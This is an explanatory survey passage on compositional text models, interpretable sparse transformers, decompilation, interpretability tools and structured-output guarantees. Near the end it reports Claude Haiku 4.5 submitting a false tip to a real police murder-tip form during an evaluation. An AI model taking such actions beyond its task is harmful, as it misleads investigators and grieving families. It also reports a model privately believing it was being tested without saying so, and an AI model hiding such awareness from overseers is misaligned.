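This trade-off may be acceptable for a shop. Only the refund command moves money, and the shop can still check it against the customer's records. The unconstrained reasoning is a bigger problem if the shop uses it as an explanation, since nothing ensures that the steps are correct or that they led to the answer.

A designer could also apply rules to the reasoning. Ray's experiments included a typed trace, in which the model writes each step as a record with fixed fields so that a program can check the intermediate results against the correct ones. The published tables don't include this version's accuracy. The nearest comparison is a JSON schema with a written rationale, which scored 36.5% in a small test with four models. Solving the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards scored 40.7%, and the answer-only schema scored 26.8%. Typed steps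 would be most useful in tasks like arithmetic, where a program can recompute each step, and less useful for facts such as a passenger's consent.

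## Experiments with compositional models of text

DisCoCat and DisCoCirc compute their answers by fixed rules, unlike a language model that reasons in free text. But the word meanings that the rules combine mostly come from data, so only experiments can show whether the answers are right.

Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011) ran the first sizeable test of DisCoCat in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*. They represented each noun by a vector of 2,000 numbers, one for how strongly the noun was associated with each of 2,000 common words in the British National Corpus. To build the table for a verb, they took each subject and object it had in the corpus, multiplied every entry of the subject's vector by every entry of the object's, and added up the resulting tables. Suppose the corpus contains only "table show result" and "map show location",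 and the values for the context word "far" are 6.6 for "table", 7 for "result", 5.6 for "map" and 5.9 for "location". The entry of "show" for "far" and "far" is then 6.6 × 7 + 5.6 × 5.9 = 79.24.

The task was to judge how similar two verbs are in a given sentence. "The table showed the result" is close in meaning to "the table expressed the result", but "the map showed the location" is closer to "the map pictured the location". Twenty-five people rated 200 such pairs, and each method was scored by how well its results correlated with their ratings. DisCoCat reached 0.21. Multiplying the word vectors entry by entry, which ignores grammar, reached 0.17, and comparing the verbs alone reached 0.16. On an older set of sentences whose verbs have no object, DisCoCat and multiplication tied at 0.17.

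Using grammar therefore helped slightly when the sentences had more grammatical structure, but people agreed with each other far more than the model agreed with them, at 0.62 for sentences with objects and 0.40 for those without. The test also didn't check whether the model used word order, since both sentences in a pair had the same subject and object in the same places.

### Stories longer than the training stories

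DisCoCirc can process whole stories. In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) tested it on stories about people walking, such as "Bob walks north. Alice walks south. Alice turns around. Bob follows Alice." The model has to determine whether two of the people are going in the same direction. Most of the researchers worked at Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers.

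The experiments tested for compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of known parts correctly after training on other combinations. Here the new combinations were stories with more people than the training stories had.

Each person's wire carries one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. The state of a qubit corresponds to a point on or inside a sphere, and in the trained model north lies near one pole and south near the other. "Turns around" rotates the sphere, while "follows" acts on two qubits together. Training sets the angles of these operations. To answer whether two people go in the same direction, the model compares their final state with a statement that they do and a statement that they do not, and chooses the better match.

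The researchers trained the model on about 390 stories with two to eight people, using an ordinary computer to simulate the qubits. The model then answered correctly on every story they simulated with up to 20 people. The computation needed for simulation grows exponentially with the size of the story, so they ran 129 stories with 21 to 30 people on H1-1, one of Quantinuum's quantum processors. H1-1 has only 20 qubits, but the program could reuse a qubit once it was no longer needed. Accuracy did not drop significantly on these larger stories.

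The researchers had used the stories with 9 to 20 people to choose among trained models, so these stories were not a clean test. They also repeated the training on five different splits of the data. All five models were perfect on short stories, but one made mistakes on longer ones, so building in the grammar does not guarantee that a model will generalise.

### Thirty turns that act like one

Each word has its own operation, so Duneau and colleagues could examine what the model had learned for each word. "Turns around" should be a rotation of exactly 180 degrees, so that turning around twice changes nothing. The model had learned a rotation that was slightly off. Thirty turns in a row should cancel out, but they had almost the same effect as one. An error of about 6 degrees per turn would explain this, since 30 × 6 = 180.

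The operation for "follows" pushes the state back towards the nearest pole, which clears the error that has built up so far. But after 15 turns without a "follows", the state is about halfway between the poles, and further turns make it more likely to end up at the wrong one.

This is a real example of how errors add up when equations hold only approximately. The model's perfect score in simulation did not reveal the error. Testing a story with thirty turns could have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to try one. Because the model's parts were readable, the researchers could see the error in a single word and work out which stories it would affect.

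They also trained a model on stories with four directions and turns to the left and right. Inspection showed that it had largely merged north with west and south with east, even though it seemed to generalise, staying above 80% accuracy in simulation as the stories grew. A single qubit is too small to keep four directions apart, and the confusion caused few errors because few of the stories ended with the two people at right angles to each other. The researchers had accidentally created this bias when they generated stories with many interactions.

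They checked this explanation by adding one more sentence to each story. When the added sentence had a person in the question turn left or right, accuracy fell. When it had one person follow the other, accuracy rose to 100%, because the merged directions no longer mattered. As with the reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems, the model had fitted most of the labels with the wrong concepts, but here the researchers could find the mistake by looking at the model's parts.

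The same model shows the difference between learned relations and those built in by design. The researchers defined "turns right" as the exact reverse of "turns left", which guarantees that a left turn followed by a right turn cancels out, whatever angle the model learns. This definition does not ensure that "turns left" is a quarter turn, or that the model represents each possible direction separately.

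### What the baselines show

For comparison, Duneau and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on the same stories. The table shows their approximate accuracy in two directions, in per cent. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Training stories | New short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoCirc | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 66 | 58 | 50 |
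| LSTM | 68 | 54 | 50 |

The researchers conclude that the baselines failed at compositional generalisation. But these networks had barely learned the short stories, so they had little to generalise from. A better test would use a transformer that answers short stories correctly.

The baselines also had a harder task. The DisCoCirc model replaces every name with "person" and tells people apart by their wires, so it cannot treat Alice differently from Bob because of her name. The transformer had to learn to ignore such differences from stories in which names made up about 62% of the vocabulary. The researchers also wrote some word relations into the DisCoCirc model by hand, such as defining "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around". Its diagrams also specify which people each sentence affects, while the transformer has to infer this from the text.

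The task itself also suits the quantum model. Which way Alice faces after a series of turns depends on whether the number of turns is odd or even, and such parity problems are hard to learn for transformers that answer directly. The quantum model can represent each turn as a half turn of a sphere, which tracks parity automatically.

Duneau and colleagues acknowledge that no fair direct comparison is possible. They attribute the transformer's poor results partly to the names and the small training set. As a fairer test, they propose giving the transformer many versions of each story with different names and averaging its answers. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say that designers would not normally write the word relations by hand. Researchers could then check whether a trained model had learned those relations itself.

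GPT-4 also scored about 50%, but on stories of every size, including the shortest, so its result does not show a failure to generalise from small stories to large ones. The researchers submitted the stories in batches of 50, which may have left the model little room to work through each one. They ran this test in April 2024, so it does not measure what the models of late 2026 can do. A current model can write down each person's direction after every sentence, or write a short program that does so.

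The transformer's results also show how much a small sample can mislead. It scored about 61% on the 129 stories that the researchers ran on the quantum processor, but about 52% on the full sets from which those stories came. The 129 stories were not a random sample, since each had to fit on 20 qubits.

### Four tests of composition

In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) tested DisCoCirc more thoroughly on an extended version of one of the bAbI tasks, which are simple reading tests. The stories describe eight people who move between eight places and pick up or drop objects, and the questions have the form "Is Andrew in the park?" Duneau compared a quantum version of DisCoCirc, simulated on an ordinary computer, with versions whose boxes are small neural networks.

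Three of the tests measure how much accuracy falls when the stories change in a particular way:

- **Productivity** is the ability to handle longer stories than those in training.
- **Substitutivity** is the ability to give the same answer when synonyms replace words, such as "journeyed" for "went".
- **Systematicity** is the ability to handle new pairings of known people and places.

If a is the accuracy on the training stories and b the accuracy on the test stories, the score is a × (1 − 2(a − b)), with a − b counted as zero if it is negative. A model with 95% accuracy in training and 75% in the test scores 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The formula penalises the drop so heavily that this is only slightly above the 0.5 a model would get by guessing every answer.

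| Test | Quantum version | Neural versions |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, the models were right on about 90% to 97% of the training stories and 70% to 80% of the test stories. They clearly generalised to some extent, but much less than the perfect scores of 2024 would suggest. On systematicity, one of the neural versions did no better than guessing.

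The fourth test, overgeneralisation, measures whether a model applies a rule even where the training data contradict it. Duneau gave some training stories wrong answers, then checked whether the trained models repeated those answers, which would indicate memorisation, or gave the right ones, which would indicate that they had learned the rule. The quantum version largely kept to the rule when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, and started to memorise significantly above that. The neural version showed no clear pattern. Its accuracy on new stories dropped about as much when all the training answers were right as when half were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising in both cases.

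Overgeneralisation is useful when the exceptions are errors in the data, but it would be harmful if the exceptions were real, such as an airline's special rule for one kind of ticket.

Duneau contributed to these scores by preparing the grammatical structures by hand, based on a parser's output, and by choosing among trained models partly for their accuracy on the harder kind of story. The study also didn't include an ordinary transformer for comparison, so it cannot show whether the grammatical structure improved the results. It does suggest that a quantum computer is not essential to them, since the neural versions did equally well on two of the three scored tests and trained faster than the simulated quantum ones, though they needed more tuning.

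### "Is somebody in the park?"

The quantum model's accuracy fell as stories got longer. To find out why, Duneau used the model's structure to compare fragments of stories that should or should not have the same effect on the answer. For example, "Andrew moves to the kitchen. Andrew moves to the park." should have the same effect as "Andrew moves to the park" alone, because only his latest location matters. These two fragments scored only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means they have the same effect. The model had not learned to discard Andrew's earlier location, partly because it represented every movement as a reversible operation, which cannot erase information.

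The model also had trouble telling who had entered a place. When asked "Is Andrew in the park?", it often wrongly answered yes if someone else had gone there, as if the question were closer to "Is somebody in the park?" Longer stories mention more visits to the park by other people, which explains the fall in accuracy.

DisCoCirc's guarantee about missing paths does not prevent this mistake. If Clara goes to the park, the box for her movement acts on the park's wire, and the question reads that wire, so whether the model ignores her depends on what the box has learned. A designer could prevent the mistake by letting movements change only the person's wire, but the model would have to store every location on that wire.

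In the talk *Compositionality in NLP*, Duneau describes such a model as "many labelled black boxes". The phrase fits both experiments. From the label, a researcher knows what a box is supposed to do and can check the box on its own, but the box may not do it. In 2024 the researchers could draw each operation on one or two spheres. The newer method of comparing fragments would also work for larger boxes and for neural networks, although Duneau notes that it gives a shallower understanding.

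### From prepared inputs to open text

The stories in these experiments use small vocabularies and sentences with known structure. *Mu-DisCoCat* (Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Quantinuum, shows how much the form of the input can matter. The team worked at University College London and the University of Amsterdam and included Sadrzadeh, a co-inventor of DisCoCat. They trained a quantum version of DisCoCat to match captions with computer-generated images of two shapes, such as a cube to the right of a cone. The model first learned the shapes from images of single objects. The researchers then kept what it had learned fixed and trained only the meanings of "left" and "right".

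The model was right 85.9% of the time on combinations absent from the training data when the researchers encoded each image by hand as a list of its shapes and their relation. With image information from CLIP, a pretrained network that links images and text, accuracy was 55.3% with one encoding and 50.0% with another. CLIP alone also scored 50.0%, which is chance. A smaller quantum model, made for current hardware, reached 72.7% in simulation, so the loss from learned inputs may be smaller than the first figures suggest. Abbaszadeh and colleagues caution that the models they compared differ greatly in size and that the results do not show a quantum advantage.

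The first obstacle with ordinary text is working out its grammatical structure. *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (Krawchuk, Khatri and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, built at Quantinuum, that converts texts of up to 6,410 words into DisCoCirc circuits. According to the paper, no earlier method covered a wide range of real text.

The tool relies on a program to link words that refer to the same person or thing. If the program links "she" to the wrong woman, the next box goes on the wrong wire, and everything someone proves from the diagram is about a different story. The tool also simplifies sentences in which a word depends on two others, dropping the longer of the two links so that the grammar forms a tree.

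A circuit also needs trained word meanings before it can answer questions, and Krawchuk and colleagues trained a model only on a small demonstration task. None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, reports a DisCoCirc model that learned from ordinary text and then answered questions about new texts. The 2011 experiment did take its word meanings from a large collection of real English, but it used them only to compare very short sentences.

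Duneau replies that a restricted kind of English is a reasonable place to start, and that legal documents and logic puzzles may be regular enough for these methods. A model that follows the rules only approximately could still be useful when training data are expensive. These uses are plausible, but none of these studies tested them.

It is also unclear whether such uses would need a quantum computer. In *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing*, Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke (2024) proved that answering questions with the quantum version of DisCoCirc is, in general, at least as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently. They argue that quantum circuits suit the model because its grammar requires meanings to combine through the tensor product. But they do not claim that the questions themselves are hard for ordinary computers, and a few lines of ordinary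 code would be enough to answer those about the stories of people walking.

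## What researchers found inside transformers built to be readable

The parts of a transformer have no labels to show researchers where to look, unlike the boxes of a DisCoCirc model. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Some researchers therefore restrict the network to few connections or simple operations during training, hoping that people can then read what it has learned.

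### Removing almost all the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

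The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to end a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, based on whether the program defined the variable as a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the sparse circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They deleted nodes, which are single neurons or single numbers that a layer reads or writes. They did this by freezing each node at its average value over the training data, so it carried no information about the current input. An automatic search removed as many nodes as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 0.15 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

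The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted Python code equally well. The researchers also tried the reverse, freezing only the circuit, and the model then did much worse at the task, which showed that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the text so far is `print("hello`. The circuit works as follows:

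1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first layer respond. One is positive for any quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the last position, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's value as its key, so most of its attention goes to the opening quote. It uses the second neuron's value as its value, so it copies the type of quote.
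3. A positive copy raises the score of the double quote, and a negative copy raises the score of the single quote.

This fully explains how the model does the task, but not everything these parts do. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training data, some had only one meaning and others did not.

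### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a list of numbers with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is nested inside another list. The circuit takes three steps:

1. Each `[` switches on a marker at its position.
2. An attention head gives nearly equal attention to every position, so its output is proportional to the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets. The model stores this number as the depth of the list.
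3. A second head compares the number with a threshold and raises the score of `]]` if the number is above it.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it shrinks as the text grows even if the number of brackets stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list of 10 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and the model closes it correctly. If the list has 40 tokens, the average is 0.05. That is below the threshold, and even below the 0.1 of a flat list of 10 tokens, so the model should wrongly close the nested list with a single bracket.

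Gao and colleagues drew this conclusion from the circuit and then confirmed it on the whole model. The model closed long nested lists wrongly, and its errors varied with the size of the stored average. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list, which raised the average. The long lists caused errors even in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read.

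The circuit had passed its original examples, so a tester would have needed to think to try long lists to find the problem. This is clear evidence that readable structure can improve predictions of what a model will do, though for a small model and a very simple behaviour. It also shows how a learned method can differ from the rule, since the sparse model learned a shortcut that works on lists of ordinary length, while the C-RASP program for brackets works on strings of every length.

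### What reading a circuit costs

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, uses two attention heads. The first head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and the second uses the name to find that place again and copy the type. The researchers are less sure of this account than of the one for quotation marks.

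The published diagrams are also simpler than the models. The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that add another 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers merged some parts that seemed redundant, which they warn can hide other functions.

The biggest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the strongest models. They found that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its readability, but they could not go far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says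 that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using simple translators called bridges to convert between their internal values. They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, changed the "type of quote" value in the sparse model, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model, but they suggest that sparse models can be useful without replacing ordinary ones.

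### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has a describable role across everything the model reads, whereas a circuit explains one task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, using conditions such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

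To score a description of a weight, the researchers removed the weight, then restored it only where the description applied, and separately only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it in the described places recovers 0.009, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.001, the description accounts for 90% of the effect and misses 10%. To pass, a description had to account for at least 75% and miss at most 25%. It also could not apply to more than half of the text, since a description that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

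The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, a description had to hold up reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

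The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The stricter tests matter because, as the first column shows, a language model could find a description that seemed to fit for 12% of the weights even in an ordinary network.

Most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. Roughly a quarter of the weights that matter most have one, which is a higher share than among all weights. A description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. For example, one weight in the stories model matters near words such as "called" and "shouted", but a reader cannot tell from this which words it makes more likely.

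### Transformers that turn into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer's operations instead of its connections in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Each part of their model chooses its inputs from a list of separate variables, and training pushes these choices to be all-or-nothing. A fixed procedure can then translate the trained model into a program. The variables mostly hold categories or a small range of values, which limits what the programs can calculate.

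Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, adapted the idea to ordinary numbers. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small network takes two numbers and returns one. Each adds its result as a new variable and leaves the old ones unchanged. Early in training, these parts read blends of many variables or positions. A temperature setting then falls from 10 to 0.1, which narrows each blend to a single variable or position.

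To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues check whether each attention head either copies from a fixed number of positions back or copies the largest or smallest recent value. They use a search program to look for a formula that reproduces each small network's outputs.

One task is to say whether the last two bits, x and y, differ. The extracted code is untidy, but multiplying it out with its published coefficients gives about

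0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

This is close to 1 when the bits differ and close to 0 when they match. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to x + y − 2xy, which gives exactly 1 and 0 in those cases. The simplified formula is easier to read, but the network only approximates it.

The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, including addition, finding a maximum and several operations on bits. They scored 0.99 on binary addition, 0.98 on balanced brackets, 0.67 on a task called div_3 and 0.02 on a physics task called magnetic. On five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, the errors were small. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate would probably be lower on a wider selection.

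The design also lets people influence which method the model learns. For example, the model normally used a small network to calculate the larger of two numbers. After the researchers removed these networks, it learned to copy the larger number through attention. A designer could use this to rule out methods that are hard to check. But the restrictions limit what the model can do, and tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

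### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started with small transformers that had no special restrictions and had each learned a single artificial task. Their method turns a network's weights into a program in a variant of RASP, which is the reverse of what Tracr does.

The first step translates the whole network into a program. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between the network's steps. But the program has a variable for every path through the network, so it grows exponentially with the number of layers. When the task is to find the most frequent character in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

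The second step removes everything that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables with standard operations such as "the same token" or "the previous position". Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which calculate each character's share and return the most common character.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

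| Tasks | Networks that handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The successful algorithmic tasks include copying, sorting and counting up from one number to another. In the sorting program, attention goes mainly to the smallest number larger than the current one, and that number becomes the next output. When no larger number exists, attention spreads over many positions, and the program ends the list.

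One of the decompiled networks checks brackets nested up to four deep. Like the sparse model, it averages over the whole text, but it avoids that model's mistake on long lists. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the start marker. The start marker occurs once, so in a text of n tokens the condition is (opening − closing)/n < 4/n, and the length cancels out. Both networks "count brackets by averaging", so a reader needs the details to see that they behave very differently on long inputs.

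Huang and colleagues argue that the networks that failed on longer inputs could not be decompiled because they contained no short program. The pattern in the table fits this, but a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a particular network has no short program. Decompilation also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs. For brackets nested up to three deep, replacing layer normalisation did not work.

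These results narrow the gap between proofs about programs and trained networks but don't close it. A proof about the 16-million-line program would also hold for the network if the linear replacement were exact, but nobody could read a program that long. The three-line program is readable, but it can pass the test of success while disagreeing with the network on up to one input in ten. Huang and colleagues think a simple program for a whole language model is unlikely, though one might exist for an individual skill such as copying.

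### Explaining ordinary networks after training

Most attempts to understand large models study the finished network without changing its architecture. This preserves the model's abilities, but the results can easily mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a faulty analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

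Restricted models do not remove this risk, because people still have to interpret the parts. The best protection is to use an explanation to predict something new, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. A made-up explanation would probably fail that test.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that a circuit can match many algorithms, and that many different circuits can match the same one. They propose comparing networks directly, without first naming the algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs do this by sorting and two by counting, and Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers from each. Their similarity measure averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. If such a test worked reliably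 on larger models, researchers could study a small, readable network and check whether a bigger one does the task the same way.

Teams working on the strongest models have put less emphasis on complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour in its current models, and those models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Researchers cannot use a sparse model to answer questions about a particular version of Claude unless something like a bridge connects the two.

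Anthropic has had more success translating a model's internal values into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a vector of these values in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which does not directly ensure that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now help monitor Anthropic's models in use but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

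Special architectures may also be less necessary than they seemed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in ordinary networks are already understandable. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons' positive or negative sides had one main function and that only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In an old image-recognition network, changes that others had made to improve learning also made nearly all last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

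Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it is hard to compare with the 0.4% and 1.5% that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for dense models. They tested weights, whereas Cammarata judged neurons, and a neuron with a clear role can have thousands of weights that make no sense individually. Their dense models were also much smaller than Qwen3-32B. They required each description to predict how removing a weight would affect the model on new text, while Cammarata's figures depend on how one decides whether a neuron has one job or two. If the neurons passed a test as strict as theirs, the case for using 100 times as much compute to get sparsity would be much weaker.

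### Readable and specified

A readable circuit shows what a model does, but people still have to decide what it should do. The error on long lists is an error only because Python requires a closing bracket for every opening one. Suppose an airline trained a sparse model on its past cancellations, and a researcher found a circuit that used the cabin class and the insurance field but ignored the booking date. The circuit would show that the model does not apply the 24-hour rule, and perhaps that the staff had not applied it either, but the researcher would need the airline's policy to know that this was a mistake.

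A system can also be specified without being readable, as when constrained decoding guarantees the format of a command. To get a comparable guarantee from a circuit, someone would have to show that the rest of the network never interferes with it. Pruning shows that the circuit is enough for the task when every other node is held at its average, but in normal use those nodes vary with the input. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces internal values with values from other inputs. The replacements are chosen so that they should make no difference if the explanation is right. This test would still use a finite sample of inputs, so it could not rule out interference on other inputs.

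## Evidence from systems in use: formatted answers and machine-checked proofs

Commercial AI services now offer constrained decoding as a standard feature. Mathematicians check AI agents' work with proof assistants, which apply a much stricter formal test. Both methods let people rely on a property of the output without understanding the model. A proof that passes the test establishes its theorem, but constrained decoding guarantees only the format, so a well-formed refund command can still issue the wrong refund.

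### What the services promise

A developer sends a JSON schema with a request and receives a record that fits it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, says the model will always follow the schema. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* both use the word "guarantee", and the latter explains that the service compiles each schema into a grammar and uses it to constrain the model.

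Further down, Anthropic says it guarantees the schema only "in most cases", and both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that an answer may be incomplete if it reaches the token limit. The service reports this cutoff outside the answer, so the developer's program has to check for the report. A program that doesn't check could accept a record that parses but is missing something.

One of Anthropic's exceptions comes without any warning. When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the model may return one with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3", and the response still completes normally. Strictly speaking, this makes the constrainer unsound. If an airline's program looks for the exact text "Basic economy" and receives "Basic Economy", it may misclassify the ticket. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values.

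Each company also supports only part of the schema language. The table shows some features that a shop might want for its refund records.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for a number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum length for a list | Yes | Only 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Maximum length for a list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fields that the model may leave out | No, but a field can be empty (null) | Up to 24 | Yes |
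| Fields that the schema does not name | No | No | Yes |

A shop that permits refunds from $1 to $100 can put that range directly in the schema it gives to OpenAI's standard models or, as Google's *Structured outputs* explains, to Gemini. OpenAI drops limits on numbers and lists for models that a customer has trained further. Anthropic's service returns an error if the schema contains a minimum or maximum, so the shop would have to list all hundred amounts or check the amount afterwards. The error is inconvenient but much better than quietly enforcing a looser rule, because the developer learns that the guarantee does not cover the range.

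The order of fields matters too, because models answer more accurately when they reason first. OpenAI's models fill in fields in schema order. Anthropic's models put all required fields before optional ones, so if a shop requires the amount but makes the explanation optional, the model writes the amount before the explanation. Adding a field for step-by-step reasoning is risky on Anthropic's service because the model may refuse the request. Anthropic recommends keeping the reasoning in the model's separate thinking, which the grammar does not restrict.

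None of the companies promises that the values are correct. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. For example, if a customer pastes in a recipe and the schema requires an order number, the model still has to fill in that field. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to return empty values in such cases. Google tells developers to validate the values and to prepare for answers that fit the schema but have the wrong meaning.

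### Why a refusal needs its own place

A schema that accepts only refund records leaves no way to express a refusal, so strictly enforcing it would turn a refusal into a refund. The airline's grammar had the same problem because it accepted only cancellations.

Putting the refusal in a text field would satisfy the schema, but the software would treat it as ordinary data. A program that extracts customers' names would store "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" as a name. The program must be able to detect a refusal before it reads the record.

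OpenAI and Anthropic let a refusal break the schema and report it separately. The sample response in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* has a `refusal` field next to where the answer would be. The response's "finish reason" is `stop`, the same as for an ordinary answer, so a program that checks only whether the model finished would miss the refusal. Anthropic makes refusal a separate stop reason, which its *Stop reasons and fallback* lists alongside reaching the token limit and completing the response naturally. The network request still counts as successful, and the customer still pays for the tokens.

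This changes the guarantee from "every response fits the schema" to roughly "every response fits the schema or carries a flag". The weaker guarantee is more useful because the model can still decline. A developer could add a refusal option to the schema, but the company that runs the model cannot count on every developer to do so.

The separate channel is only for refusals on safety grounds, so it does not cover a cancellation request from an airline passenger who isn't entitled to one. The developer still needs to permit a value such as `no_action` for that case, and the model still has to select it.

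### A false tip that went through

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The submission falsely indicated that the sender might have information about a murder listed on the site.

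The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and the company judged that all four had minimal impact. The police objected that such cases involve grieving families and investigators, and said that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

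The website accepted the submission, and a stricter schema would not have prevented this, because the model could have supplied a name, a date and a case number if the form had required them. The tip was unacceptable because the model had no information about the murder and because a test should not have reached a real police site.

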